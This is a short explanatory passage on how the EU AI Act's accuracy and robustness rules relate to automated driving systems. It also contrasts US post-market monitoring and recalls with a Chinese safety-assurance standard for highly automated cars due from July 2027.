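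Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. A single accuracy figure measured in clear weather would hardly be enough for a system expected to work in fog.

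These articles don't apply directly to an ordinary car's driving system, which falls under separate EU legislation on approving vehicles. Instead, the AI Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components under that legislation.

Countries also differ in when they demand evidence. According to Digital Trends, the US relies largely on monitoring vehicles in use and recalling them if regulators find a defect, so some risks become apparent only on the road. From July 2027, a Chinese standard will require makers of more highly automated cars to have a safety-assurance process, meet performance requirements for responding to hazards and have outside organisations run confirmatory tests.
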